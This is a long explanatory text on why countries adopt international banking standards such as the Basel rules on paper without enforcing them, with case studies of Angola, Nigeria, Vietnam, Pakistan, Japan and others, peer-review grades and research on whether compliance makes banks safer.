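An agency may resist strict enforcement because it would be embarrassing. If the agency forces a bank to close, people will ask why it did not notice the problem earlier. In the 1980s, the American regulator of savings and loan institutions relaxed its accounting rules instead, betting that the high interest rates ruining the industry would soon fall.

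A failed vote in parliament is public, so it cannot produce mock compliance. The other failures are harder to see and to tell apart, because the bank in the example publishes the same 10% ratio whether a minister is protecting it, its supervisor cannot judge the loans, or its managers have hidden the files.

Governments can exploit the confusion between being unable and being unwilling to apply a rule. A government that has promised reforms in return for an IMF loan would rather blame incapable officials than admit that it never meant to enforce the reforms. It can also keep those officials incapable by underfunding their agency. The number of inspectors therefore does not show whether a country is unable or unwilling.

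### When pretending pays

When investors and the IMF press a government to adopt a standard, its own banks may press it not to apply the standard. The costs of compliance come early and fall on a few firms, while the benefits, such as a lower risk of crisis, come later and are spread across everyone. Sound banks may want strict enforcement against weaker rivals, but those rivals will lobby harder because their survival is at stake. The finance ministry may side with the weaker banks if honest accounts would leave the state with a large bill for rescues.

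Adopting the rule without applying it satisfies both sides, provided that outsiders cannot easily find out. Walter therefore predicts that the gap between formal and real compliance will be largest where both the compliance cost and the monitoring cost are high. He sorts the main international financial standards of the time accordingly:

| | Low compliance cost | High compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
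| **Low monitoring cost** | IMF standards for publishing economic data | None listed |
| **High monitoring cost** | Other standards on openness in economic policy | Bank supervision, accounting, corporate governance, money laundering |

To test the prediction, Walter compared the stricter of the IMF's data standards with accounting standards. Under the data standard, a government publishes economic statistics on a set schedule. This costs private firms little, and the IMF's website shows whether each country meets the requirements. Accounting standards can force companies to reveal losses and debts, and even experts struggle to judge how closely a country follows them. These were the results at the end of 2003:

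| Countries | Met the IMF data standard | Followed international or US accounting standards |
|---|---|---|
| All with available information | 29% | 30% |
| Emerging markets in a major bond index | 58% | 29% |
| 18 with major banking crises in the past decade | 78% | 6% |
| 10 major East Asian economies | 80% | 0% |

The pattern fits Walter's prediction, but the test cannot separate the effect of how expensive a standard is to meet from the effect of how hard it is to monitor. The data standard is cheap to meet and easy to monitor, while accounting standards are expensive to meet and hard to monitor, so either factor alone could explain the difference. Separating them would require a standard that is expensive to meet but easy to monitor, and Walter's table has no example of one. If his reasoning is right, governments would either apply such a standard or openly refuse it, since pretending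 to comply would not work.

The accounting figures also don't measure mock compliance. The zero for East Asia means that no government there had fully adopted the standards, which anyone could see by reading the national rules. Several had adopted parts of the standards or revised their own rules in the same direction. Walter acknowledges that the pressure to adopt accounting standards was fairly weak. It was strong for bank capital, and 90% of countries in a World Bank survey he cites had adopted the 8% minimum. High costs may therefore lead to open refusal when outside pressure is weak, and to mock compliance only when it is strong.

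Even under the data standard, the IMF can easily see whether a government has published a figure, but it cannot check whether the figure is accurate. Thailand began posting data under the standard in September 1996, less than a year before its currency collapsed.

### What a crisis changes

A banking crisis makes adoption more attractive but real compliance more expensive. Foreign investors no longer trust the country's banks, and the IMF may require reforms in return for a loan, so the government has good reason to announce that it will follow international standards. But the crisis also leaves the banks with many more bad loans. If the bank in the example really had bad loans of 24 before the crisis, it could have reported them honestly without raising new capital. With bad loans of 120, it would have to raise 24 in new capital when few investors want to buy bank shares. If most banks are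 in the same position, the government has to provide the capital or let them fail.

Walter considers forbearance understandable in these conditions and sometimes unavoidable, since strict rules could close much of the banking system at once. Forbearance gives banks time to recover through earnings, but it can also lead to new losses. South Korea let its banks expand quickly into consumer lending, especially credit cards, to help them rebuild profits. When the credit boom ended, the banks had another set of bad loans.

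Paper rules are even riskier when a government also relaxes other controls. The IMF's programmes in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand required further financial deregulation alongside the new standards. Stronger supervision was supposed to make deregulation safe, but banks gained new freedoms whether or not anyone was applying the capital rules. Walter suggests that countries should delay substantial deregulation until their supervision has proved effective.

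Singapore, by contrast, demanded more than the Basel rules did. It set the minimum ratio at 12%, and from December 1998 at least 10 percentage points of that had to be Tier 1 capital. Its banks held much more, in one case over 40%. Hong Kong also set a minimum of 12%. Walter interprets this as a signal. When investors suspect that many Asian banks are reporting false ratios, they can't tell an honest bank at 8% from a dishonest one, so the honest bank holds extra capital to set itself apart.

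As Indonesia's 19.3% shows, a high ratio is a limited signal because it can also come from generous accounting. Singapore's high ratio was probably convincing because its rules on bad loans were also strict. Singapore could be strict because the crisis had damaged its banks and companies less than those of Indonesia or Thailand. Walter gives the lighter damage as the main reason for Singapore's better compliance and rejects the idea that an independent regulator was responsible. The regulator's head was the deputy prime minister, who was also the finance minister.

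Walter's later book, *Governing finance* (2008), looks more closely at domestic politics and business in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, and finds "varying degrees" of mock compliance. The depth of the crisis still matters, but so do lasting features of the economy such as family ownership of firms. Families that control both companies and their access to bank credit lose more from strict lending and disclosure rules, and their losses don't end with the crisis. Walter also concludes that outside pressure achieves little without support from domestic politicians, institutions and firms.

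Chey reached a similar conclusion about outside pressure, but gave more weight to the regulator. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all complied formally with Basel I for most of the period from 1988 to 2003, partly because of market pressure. Real compliance also required enforcement at home, which depended partly on the regulator's independence. Chey found a high degree of real compliance only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in South Korea in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Korean case does not fit well with a simple theory that crises produce mock compliance, because South Korea was among the countries hit hardest by the Asian financial crisis.

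## Why did some countries apply the rules and others only pretend to?

Countries outside the Basel Committee faced similar pressure from abroad to look well regulated, but they responded very differently. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), from the Oxford project that Jones led, examines eleven countries and regions in depth. It concludes that the response depended largely on what politicians, regulators and big banks at home each stood to gain or lose.

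All eleven cases are low-income or lower-middle-income. One of them is the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU), whose eight members share a central bank and banking rules. The researchers worked from archives and from interviews with more than 200 regulators, bank employees and other experts. The interviews took place between September 2016 and February 2018, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Developing countries navigating global banking standards*. Jones then counted how many of 18 components of Basel II and III each case had adopted by January 2019:

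| Country or region | Components adopted, out of 18 | Who or what drove the outcome | Study's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 14 | Politicians' development policy | Ambitious implementation |
| Rwanda | 10 | Politicians' development policy | Ambitious implementation |
| WAEMU | 10 | IMF and World Bank | Ambitious implementation |
| Ghana | 8 | Politicians' development policy | Ambitious implementation |
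| Tanzania | 8 | Regulator | Selective implementation |
| Kenya | 7 | Regulator | Selective implementation |
| Nigeria | 6 | Regulator | Mock compliance |
| Bolivia | 5 | Regulator | Selective implementation |
| Angola | 5 | Politicians | Mock compliance |
| Vietnam | 3 | Politicians | Mock compliance |
| Ethiopia | 0 | Politicians' development policy | No implementation |

The labels mix adoption with enforcement. Jones calls a country "ambitious" if it adopted at least one of the harder components, such as the liquidity rules, and "selective" if it kept to the simpler methods and basic capital requirements. Both labels describe written rules, while "mock compliance" describes what happened afterwards, so an "ambitious" country may have changed nothing in its banks. Ghana's major reforms began in 2017 and WAEMU's new rules took effect in 2018, so the interviews ended too early to show much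 about enforcement in either. Of the four ambitious adopters, only Pakistan had a long record with the newer rules.

Even counts of written rules differ by source. Jones and Zeitz (2019) report in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* that Bolivia told the Financial Stability Institute it had adopted all ten components of Basel II by 2015, as many as Norway. Jones's team found no components in force there in 2015 and only five in 2019. The likely explanation is that a 2013 law provided for all of Basel II, including banks' use of their own models, but the authorities implemented only part of it. Someone who checked Bolivia's survey reply against the law might well have accepted it.

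### What pushed countries towards the rules, and away from them

Jones found that countries rarely adopted Basel II or III mainly because they worried about unsafe banks. Three of the four pressures to adopt the rules came from politicians who wanted foreign capital, banks that planned to expand abroad, and regulators who wanted to keep up with their foreign colleagues.

The fourth pressure came from the IMF and the World Bank, which train regulators and attach conditions to loans. They did not always favour the newer rules. Belize reported that it was avoiding Basel II on the IMF's direct advice, while the IMF strongly encouraged adoption in French-speaking West Africa.

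Four pressures discouraged countries from applying the rules. Governments that steer credit towards chosen industries have little use for rules that assume banks lend on commercial grounds. Politicians and business owners who use banks to fund their allies don't want inspectors reading the loan files. Some regulators doubt that complex rules suit their country. And banks that operate only at home, especially weak ones, would pay to comply with the new rules without gaining any business abroad.

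Jones and Zeitz tested some of the international pressures statistically. For each country outside the Basel Committee, they calculated the average number of Basel II components adopted by the countries it had a particular link with, such as those where its banks had subsidiaries. In the 2008 data, which cover 96 countries, an increase of one component in the average for the places where a country's banks operated was associated with about 0.6 more components at home. The same increase among fellow members of a regulators' network was associated with about 1.1 more.

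By 2013, China, Brazil and other large economies had joined the committee, which left 65 countries in the sample. Neither link was still statistically significant. Instead, countries tended to match others with the same credit rating, which compete with them for investment. Smaller countries may therefore care more about attracting investment than about helping their banks expand. But countries with the same rating, or in the same network, are alike in many other ways, and the models can control for only some of these similarities.

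The newer analysis also found that more corrupt countries adopted less of Basel II, with a typical difference in corruption scores corresponding to almost one fewer component. Jones and Zeitz found no such effect in their 2017 regressions, so it is unclear whether corruption discourages even adoption on paper.

### Who led

In Ghana, the New Patriotic Party pushed for the Basel rules because it wanted the country to become a financial hub for West Africa, an aim its allies in the central bank shared. Its rival, the National Democratic Congress, cared more about directing finance to productive industries and supporting local banks. Work on the rules advanced when the New Patriotic Party was in office and stalled otherwise. Rwanda's government showed little interest in anything beyond Basel I until 2015, then committed to adopting Basel II and III rapidly, partly to make Kigali a financial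 centre.

In Kenya, regulators led the adoption of the rules. The central bank is highly independent and has close ties to international policy circles, and it met little resistance because Kenyan banks already had a fair amount of capital. Bolivia's regulator was just as keen to adopt the rules, but politicians added their own provisions to the country's 2013 law so that the government could direct credit to serve growth and financial inclusion. In WAEMU, the regional central bank adopted the rules with strong encouragement from the IMF. National governments and most banks took little part, which made enforcement harder.

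Jones's framework also allows for banks to lead, but they were not the main force in any of the eleven cases. Banks in poor countries are usually too small to dominate politics as large banks can in rich ones. Their influence is less direct, because politicians and regulators who need foreign money consider how investors and regulators abroad will react.

Mock compliance becomes likely when the same people have strong reasons both to adopt the rules and to avoid enforcing them. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Pathways to convergence and divergence* describes two versions. In one, politicians want to impress investors but also want to keep control over who gets loans. In the other, regulators want to help their banks expand and to earn the respect of foreign colleagues, but fear that real enforcement would reveal how weak other banks are. Countries can also adopt a rule only on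 paper when it is a condition of a loan and nobody at home supports it.

### Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam

Angola's banks mainly moved oil money abroad and financed trade. They often lent without collateral, and political insiders received banking licences. This helped the government secure support, so it had good reason to keep supervision weak. In 2011, assessors found Angola compliant or largely compliant with only eight of the 25 Basel Core Principles then in force. Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen explain in *Angola* that the government then had to look stricter because the country's banks risked losing their links to foreign banks. A balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and falling oil prices from 2014 had made the country more vulnerable, while regulation abroad was changing.

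Between 2014 and 2016, Angola's authorities drafted 41 new regulations and moved ahead with Basel II. Politicians appointed central bankers with private-sector experience, which helped reassure foreign banks. But these officials remained loyal to the president, José Eduardo dos Santos, and designed the reforms to preserve the regime's privileges. The private banks did not demand strict enforcement either, because it would have hurt their owners' interests in other parts of the financial sector. Political lending continued, and enforcement varied widely across the sector.

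Nigeria's regulators, by contrast, thought Basel II would make the country's large banking sector safer and help its banks compete abroad, according to Dafe in *Nigeria*. The banks with foreign operations agreed. Weak enforcement had contributed to a banking crisis that began in 2009. The crisis strengthened the case for reform, and Basel II took effect in 2014.

But strict enforcement would have forced the regulator to intervene in several fragile, mostly domestic banks. Those banks lent to local businesses and employed many people. Closing them would have angered politicians and might have frightened depositors at other banks. When the oil price fell in 2014 and a recession followed in 2016, the regulator slowed down. Some banks were also unable or unwilling to supply the data supervisors needed.

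Nigeria received the same label as Angola even though it scored much better on formal supervision, meeting or largely meeting 18 of the 25 Core Principles in 2012. That makes sense if the main obstacle in Nigeria was the damage enforcement would do, since a capable supervisor has as much reason as an incapable one to postpone a test it expects a bank to fail.

In Vietnam, the ruling Communist Party was divided over the standards. Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh write in *Vietnam* that reformers wanted to use them to discipline the state-owned banks. Conservatives feared that "capitalist rules" would expose how weak those banks were, but they also wanted the growth that foreign trade and investment could bring. The central bank could not settle the matter independently because it was a government agency that both regulated the state-owned banks and represented the state on their boards.

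In the years after 2006, the central bank endorsed the rules and published a plan to comply with Basel II by 2010. Then a banking crisis hit, and both factions agreed to hold back on enforcement. Full enforcement would have forced the state to cover its banks' capital shortfall, either by spending public money when the budget was already in trouble or by letting in foreign investors, which the leadership had long resisted.

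Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh date Vietnam's mock compliance to roughly 2006–13 and see more genuine implementation from 2014, when the economy was recovering and the banks had come to favour the rules. This partly conflicts with the study's table. Jones's team found that Vietnam had adopted no components of Basel II or III by 2015, so the three components labelled as mock compliance in 2019 all date from the supposedly more genuine period. Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh also report a high level of forbearance, so enforcement probably improved but remained weak.

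### Pakistan, Tanzania and Ethiopia

Pakistan is the clearest case of a country outside the committee that adopted the newer rules widely and applied them. It adopted Basel I and the Core Principles as conditions of IMF and World Bank loans, and small banks at first lacked the capacity to comply. But Naqvi, in *Pakistan*, judges that compliance has been largely real since the mid-2000s, because politicians, regulators and the large banks all came to want the rules. Politicians hoped to export financial services. The regulator used the standards to push small banks into mergers, whereas Nigeria's regulator held back because it feared what would happen to weak banks.

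After the 2008 global financial crisis, Pakistan's regulators lost much of their faith in Basel II, but large private banks lobbied them to continue because the banks had already paid for new systems and wanted to use the Basel name when they expanded abroad. Pakistan has continued to implement the Basel rules since the Oxford study. In September 2025, the central bank told banks to begin the second phase of Basel III, according to ProPakistani's *SBP Asks Banks to Undertake Basel III Reforms* (2025).

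The rules may also have been fairly easy for Pakistan's banks to meet. In 2016, credit to the government in Pakistan was 28.6% of GDP, while credit to the private sector was only 16.5%. Basel lets regulators apply a risk weight of zero to local-currency loans to their own government, so a bank that lends mostly to the state needs little capital. In Vietnam, credit to the private sector was 123.8% of GDP, and honest accounting there could have revealed far larger losses. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Angola's credit was split about evenly between the government and the private sector.

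Tanzania shows that a country can move from rules on paper to more serious ones. A 1991 law contained a simplified version of Basel I, which the IMF and the World Bank had encouraged through loan conditions and technical help. Enforcement was weak for almost two decades. Gray's *Tanzania* attributes this partly to banks and powerful politicians who had nothing to gain from stricter supervision. The banks also did little business abroad, so they had no foreign investors to reassure.

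The pace changed in Tanzania after 2009 under a new central bank governor with an international outlook. The East African Community, a regional bloc, was also trying to align its members' banking rules. Tanzania adopted parts of Basel II and III from 2017, but wrote separate requirements for development banks, which lend for purposes such as industry or farming. Politicians wanted the state to play a larger role in lending, and the separate rules let it do so openly. Larger and foreign-owned banks were ready for the new rules, but many small banks struggled to prepare.

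Ethiopia also wanted to direct lending, and simply refused to adopt Basel II and III. It has a capital requirement from Basel I, and its regulators refer to the Core Principles as good practice. Weis explains in *Ethiopia* that the government was trying to copy the East Asian economies that had industrialised with the help of state-controlled credit. State-owned institutions dominated the banking sector, and the law kept foreign banks out. Private banks benefited from this protection, so they did not object.

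The comparison with Angola suggests that governments are more likely to pretend when their banks depend on foreign partners. Both governments wanted to decide who received credit, although Ethiopia's motive was mainly industrial policy, and Weis found few signs of political favours there. Angola's banks could not do their main business without foreign partners. Ethiopia's banks had no plans to expand abroad and no foreign competitors at home, so the government could refuse the rules without losing much. This was beginning to change at the time of the study, because Ethiopian banks were running short of capital to finance growth. If Ethiopia comes to depend on foreign money, its government will find it harder to refuse the rules openly.

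### Why pretending can last for years

Dafe and Engebretsen (2023), in *Tussle for space*, compare Angola, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam to find out when a government is both willing and able to keep up mock compliance. They identify three conditions that work together:

- Openly rejecting the standard would be expensive, because the country's banks depend on business abroad.
- Real compliance would have a high political cost.
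- The state controls profitable markets.

The first two conditions explain why a government would want to pretend, and they closely resemble Walter's account of outside pressure and compliance cost. The third helps explain how the government gets away with pretending, probably because foreign firms want a share of the country's market and have little interest in quarrelling with the government that controls access to it. Angola and Nigeria have oil, and Vietnam has a fast-growing economy with a large state sector.

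Tanzania before 2009 clearly lacked the first condition, since its banks focused on the domestic market. It still had rules that it barely enforced, but this pattern came from loan conditions and ended once the central bank's leadership changed. Four countries are too few to tell whether all three conditions are necessary or whether two would be enough.

The third condition also suggests that mock compliance doesn't always depend on secrecy. Walter expected governments to pretend where outsiders can't easily check whether a rule is applied. But assessors had already found in 2011 that Angola met fewer than a third of the Core Principles, so foreign banks had good reason to doubt that a burst of new regulations would be enforced. Some of these banks may have needed a regulation to show their own supervisors more than they needed proof that it worked. If this inference is right, better information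 alone would not have ended the pretence.

### Did foreign banks push for the rules?

Foreign banks might favour the Basel rules wherever they operate. They already meet the rules at home, so they avoid reporting in two different ways if the host country adopts them too. Adoption can also hurt local competitors that find the rules expensive. In their 2017 article, Jones and Zeitz name large foreign banks among the reasons for deeper adoption.

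Jones and Zeitz's own regressions do not support this. They found no relationship between the share of banking assets in foreign hands and the number of components a country had adopted, for either Basel II or Basel III. The estimated effects were close to zero, in samples of 59 and 52 countries. Deeper adoption was associated with having domestic banks that operated abroad.

The total share of foreign banks may be the wrong measure, because it ignores where the banks come from. In 2008, Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, and Colombia had adopted six components of Basel II. Some of Madagascar's came from Mauritius and Mali, which had adopted much less, and Madagascar had adopted one. Jones and Zeitz (2019) account for this by measuring adoption in the foreign banks' home countries. On its own, that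 measure was linked to adoption in the host country, but the link was no longer significant once they included the other international connections.

Jones had expected foreign banks to lobby for the rules, but in the case studies they usually adapted to local conditions and took much the same position as domestic banks. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Key findings* also concludes that global banks, the IMF and the World Bank put less direct pressure on these countries than people had assumed, with important exceptions.

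In Tanzania, one of the exceptions, large commercial banks showed little interest at first but later pushed for faster adoption, partly because of pressure from their parent companies. Foreign banks also had indirect effects. In Vietnam, competition from them helped persuade local banks to support Basel II, and regulators wanted a "common language" with the foreign banks' home supervisors. In Pakistan, staff who moved from foreign to local banks brought their knowledge of the rules.

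On balance, the evidence suggests that a country's own banks expanding abroad matter more than foreign banks entering its market. The regressions cover only adoption, but the Angolan case suggests the same is true of enforcement. Foreign banks were important in Angola and the government wanted to reassure them, yet political lending continued.

### How well do the labels hold up?

Jones's framework uses four pressures in each direction to explain only eleven cases, three of which are mock compliance. With so many possible causes, it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. The researchers also built the framework partly from these same cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it. A better test would be to predict enforcement in countries the team did not study, before looking at what happened there.

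The evidence on enforcement is also indirect, since much of it comes from interviews with regulators and bankers, many of whom have reason to make the system look better than it is. Direct evidence, like the two sets of accounts that exposed DBS Thai Danu, is rare. Some comes from bank failures, which force someone to examine the bank's accounts.

Vietnam had such a failure in October 2022. After police arrested the property developer Truong My Lan, depositors rushed to withdraw money from Saigon Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, and the central bank took control of it. In 2024 a court convicted Lan of embezzling about $12.5 billion from the bank, which she had secretly controlled through shares held in other people's names. It also convicted a senior central bank inspector of taking $5.2 million in bribes to cover up the bank's condition.

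The inspection took place in 2017 and 2018, when Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh regard compliance as more genuine. The collapse therefore supports Jones's less favourable label, at least for this bank. But in the study, both party factions had agreed to hold back enforcement so as not to expose weak banks during a crisis, whereas here an inspector took bribes to hide the condition of a single bank. A change in the leadership's attitude would not have been enough to stop the bribery.

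Ghana's failures came to light because the Bank of Ghana acted. Between August 2017 and January 2019, it withdrew the licences of nine banks and found that some had obtained them with capital that did not exist. The closures fit the label "ambitious", since Nigeria's regulator avoided such difficult steps. They also show that some banks had been meeting Ghana's older, much simpler capital rules only on paper. The timing fits Jones's account of party politics, because the New Patriotic Party had returned to office in January 2017. A new government can also expose bad banks at less political risk than an old one, because it can blame its predecessor for them.

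## Do rich countries comply better, and does compliance make banks safer?

All eleven cases in the Oxford study are poor countries, so the study cannot show whether rich countries comply better. It also leaves open how much it matters when a country adopts a capital rule only on paper, since little is lost if applying the rule would not have made banks safer. Rich countries do depart from international standards, often openly. The evidence that fuller compliance makes banks safer is mixed, partly because both compliance and safety are hard to measure.

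### How the Basel Committee grades its members

Since 2012, members of the Basel Committee have reviewed one another's rules under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). The committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure. The country under review first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its regulations with the Basel text line by line, with two experts on each part, and list every place where the national rule may be weaker. They estimate how much each weakness changes the reported ratios of a sample of banks that normally covers at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. Where they have no usable figures, they rely on judgement.

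The grade depends on the combined effect of these weaknesses:

| Grade | Effect on financial stability or on fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (called "materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

A stricter rule in one area cannot make up for a weaker one in another. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade.

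By the end of 2016, the Basel Committee had graded all 27 members on the main capital rules. According to its *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), 15 were compliant, including Brazil, China, India and Mexico. The United States, South Korea and Indonesia were largely compliant. The nine EU countries on the committee, which the reviewers assessed as a group, were materially non-compliant, the lowest overall grade any member received.

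The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) found that the EU fully met the standard on eight of 14 components, came close on four and failed on two. One failure concerned banks' own models of credit risk, mainly the treatment of loans to companies and governments. The worse failure was that EU law exempted certain derivatives trades from a Basel III requirement to hold capital against the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party to it has become less creditworthy. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that the EU often claims to lead on global financial standards.

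American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime* reported that the United States was compliant on seven of 13 components and largely compliant on four. It fell short on the other two, securitisation (the bundling of loans into securities) and the standard method for market risk. The US and EU overall grades are each exactly one step above the grade for their worst component, so a single exemption for derivatives may have determined the EU's overall grade.

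Later reviews of two other rules, one on stable funding and one on large exposures to a single borrower, showed the same pattern. The first ten members the committee reviewed, including Argentina, India and Indonesia, were compliant on both. The EU was rated "largely compliant" on both, according to Finadium, and so was the United States, according to riskcompliance.biz. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported the same two ratings for Britain.

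These grades favour countries that can change their rules quickly, because they count any correction finalised before an agreed cut-off date. Reviewers originally found more than 1,200 deviations from the capital rules, and members corrected most of them during the review. A regulator that can amend its own rules can make corrections more easily than the EU, where the main provisions are in legislation that governments and the European Parliament have to agree on. India's better grade may therefore be partly due to easier procedures.

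A more serious limit is that reviewers grade only the written rules. Under the handbook, they are not supposed to check whether banks apply a regulation that matches the Basel text, and according to the committee's 2014 statement on the EU, reviews don't cover how supervisors work in practice. The bank in the earlier example, which kept 30 of worthless loans on its books at full value, could operate in a country with the top grade. So the reviews can't show that India or China enforces its rules better than Germany does. They do show that some of the countries with the most influence over the Basel text left parts of it out of their own rules. Since no low-income country sits on the committee, the reviews also provide no evidence about the poorest countries that import the rules.

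### Late rules

Members also depart from the standards by missing deadlines. The stable funding rule, which requires banks to finance long-term assets with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn quickly, was due in January 2018. In the Basel Committee's 2020 count, 12 members had it in force, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Indonesia and South Africa. The EU, the United States, Japan and Switzerland did not, so wealth did not ensure that members met the deadline. India, Mexico and Turkey were also late.

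The Basel Committee postponed the deadline for the final Basel III package by a year, to January 2023, because of the pandemic. It reports that 47% of members had put the whole package into force by the end of September 2026. Around 85% were applying the new credit risk rules and the floor on capital requirements calculated with banks' own models, but only a little over 40% were applying the new market risk rules.

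The EU began to apply most of the package in January 2025, two years late, and postponed the market risk rules to January 2027. Britain set January 2027 as the start date for most of its version. American regulators proposed theirs in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and still had no final rule at the end of 2025. Nearly all members have announced that their banks must apply the standards by April 2027.

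Each delay makes the next easier to defend. *Basel under siege* (Christie, 2025) describes European banks asking the EU to go slowly because American deregulation might put them at a disadvantage, while American banks asked for relief so that European banks would not outdo them. Both groups could be sincere, since a bank that meets a stricter rule before its rivals bears a cost they avoid.

That cost may have been smaller than the banks said. *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025), a speech by the Basel Committee's secretary general, compares successive estimates for 29 large international banks. In 2017, the median bank expected the final package to raise its minimum capital by about 8%, and some expected 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024, the median estimate was roughly zero. Esho suspects that some banks changed their portfolios to reduce the effect and that some had inflated their first estimates.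 He also plays down the delays, because the parts furthest behind typically account for only about 5% of risk-weighted assets. This is a fair point about the EU, but less reassuring about a country that has postponed the whole package.

The committee publishes each member's progress, so delays are public. Under the new handbook, a member without final rules by the assessment date receives a temporary grade of "non-compliant". But the committee cannot impose penalties, and its reviews of how the EU and the United States calculate risk-weighted assets under the new rules are not due until the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the original deadline.

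The EU and the United States can be openly late in adopting the Basel rules because foreign banks and investors will deal with their banks anyway. Angola could not count on that. The prediction that countries will adopt imported standards only on paper therefore applies to states that depend on foreign approval, not to poor states in general.

### Japan's tax assets

Some rich countries have also only pretended to comply. Japan did so around 2003, when its major banks relied on expected tax savings for most of their Tier 1 capital. The accounting is legitimate up to a point. Suppose a bank makes provisions of 100 for bad loans, but the tax authority will accept the deduction only once the losses are final. At a tax rate of 40%, the bank can expect to pay 40 less in tax later. It records that 40 as an asset, so its capital falls by only 60.

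The bank will save the 40 only if it earns enough profit to owe tax. If it keeps losing money, the asset is worthless and cannot help repay depositors. Regulators require capital to protect depositors against such losses, but this kind of capital disappears when they occur. Japanese banks had been losing money on bad loans for a decade, so the forecasts of future profit were especially doubtful.

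Capital at Resona, one of the country's largest banking groups, depended heavily on those forecasts. In May 2003, its auditors agreed to count three years of expected tax savings instead of the five the bank wanted. That change alone pushed its main capital ratio down to about 2%, half the 4% minimum for Japanese banks without foreign operations. The government then put almost ¥2 trillion into the bank.

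Japan had a seat on the Basel Committee, a large and skilled bureaucracy and no need for IMF loans, so neither a lack of capacity nor exclusion from the drafting can explain what happened. Walter's reasoning about compliance cost explains it better, because honest accounts would have cost the state a lot of money. His reasoning about secrecy fits less well, because banks disclosed their tax assets and any analyst could subtract them from capital. As in Angola, people who could tell that the figures were misleading did not necessarily act on that knowledge.

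### Who sells anonymous companies?

Enforcement is easier to compare across many countries for money laundering rules than for bank capital rules. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that writes the money laundering rules, expects authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company, so firms that set up companies for clients should ask for proof of identity.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,000 emails to some 3,700 incorporation firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. They varied the emails at random. Some seemed to come from customers who posed a high risk of corruption or terrorism, some mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money to avoid them.

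Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standard significantly more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and firms in poorer developing countries also did better than those in rich countries. Firms were no more careful when reminded of the rules, and they were considerably less careful when offered extra money.

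This is better evidence on compliance than the committee's grades or the regulators' survey replies, because the researchers observed what firms did when they thought a customer was asking. But a firm that answers an email carelessly might still demand a passport before it registers anything, and many firms never replied, which could mean they were cautious or just busy.

The ranking probably reflects outside pressure. From about 2000, rich countries threatened tax havens with blacklists, and many havens responded by licensing and inspecting their incorporation firms. Nobody had the leverage to threaten the United States, where the law at the time did not require these firms to identify a company's owners. A 2021 law required most companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

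Small states with no say in a rule came to apply it better than the states that wrote it, so a country can apply an imported standard well. But these havens were unusual because selling companies to foreigners was a large part of their business, the threat to that business was specific, and an outsider could test a firm's conduct with an email. A foreign investor cannot so easily test whether a bank has admitted its losses.

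### Are banks safer where supervision scores better?

Studies of this question usually compare banks across countries with different scores on the Basel Core Principles. These scores cover supervisory practice as well as the law, so they should reflect enforcement better than the Basel Committee's own peer reviews do.

Many of the studies measure a bank's safety by its Z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which profit would have to fall to wipe out the bank's own funds:

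Z = (own funds ÷ assets + return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The bank in the earlier example reported own funds of 5.3% of its assets. If it normally earns 1% on its assets, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its Z-score is (5.3 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 3.1. A higher score means a safer bank.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, studied more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They found no robust relationship between banks' Z-scores and their country's compliance, either overall or with individual groups of principles. They also calculated a Z-score for each banking system as a whole, in case good supervision does more to prevent systemic crises than individual bank failures, and again found no relationship.

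*Banking on the principles* (2008), an earlier study by the same two economists and Thierry Tressel, measured soundness with Moody's financial strength ratings. It found that banks had better ratings in countries that complied with the principles on information, which require banks to report accurate financial data to supervisors and the market. This would make sense if hidden losses are the main weakness of capital rules. But a rating agency may give higher ratings to banks whose accounts it can read, and the larger study, which used Z-scores, did not find the same link.

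*Basel Compliance and Financial Stability*, by Bitar, Ben Naceur and colleagues, found more favourably that compliance with the Core Principles had a strong positive effect on the stability of conventional banks. The effect was also positive, but weaker, for Islamic banks, which follow religious rules against interest. Nearly all the benefit came from higher capital ratios. The other parts of the Z-score, which concern profits and how much they vary, got worse.

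That detail matters because the Z-score is calculated from the capital a bank reports. Counting the hidden losses of the bank in the example reduces its own funds to only 2.8% of its assets and its Z-score to about 1.9, compared with the 3.1 calculated from its published accounts. A country where banks hide losses can therefore look safer in such a study than one where supervisors make banks report them. Bitar and colleagues interpret the higher ratios as a sign that banks want closer ties with the global financial system. That aim gives banks a reason to hold more capital, but also to overstate how much they hold.

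Compliance might also affect banks' efficiency, meaning how well they turn their resources into loans and services. *Does Basel compliance matter for bank performance?* studied publicly listed banks in a range of countries and found no association between efficiency and compliance, either overall or with any individual chapter of the Core Principles. Stricter supervision therefore did not seem to make these banks less efficient, which removes one possible objection to it.

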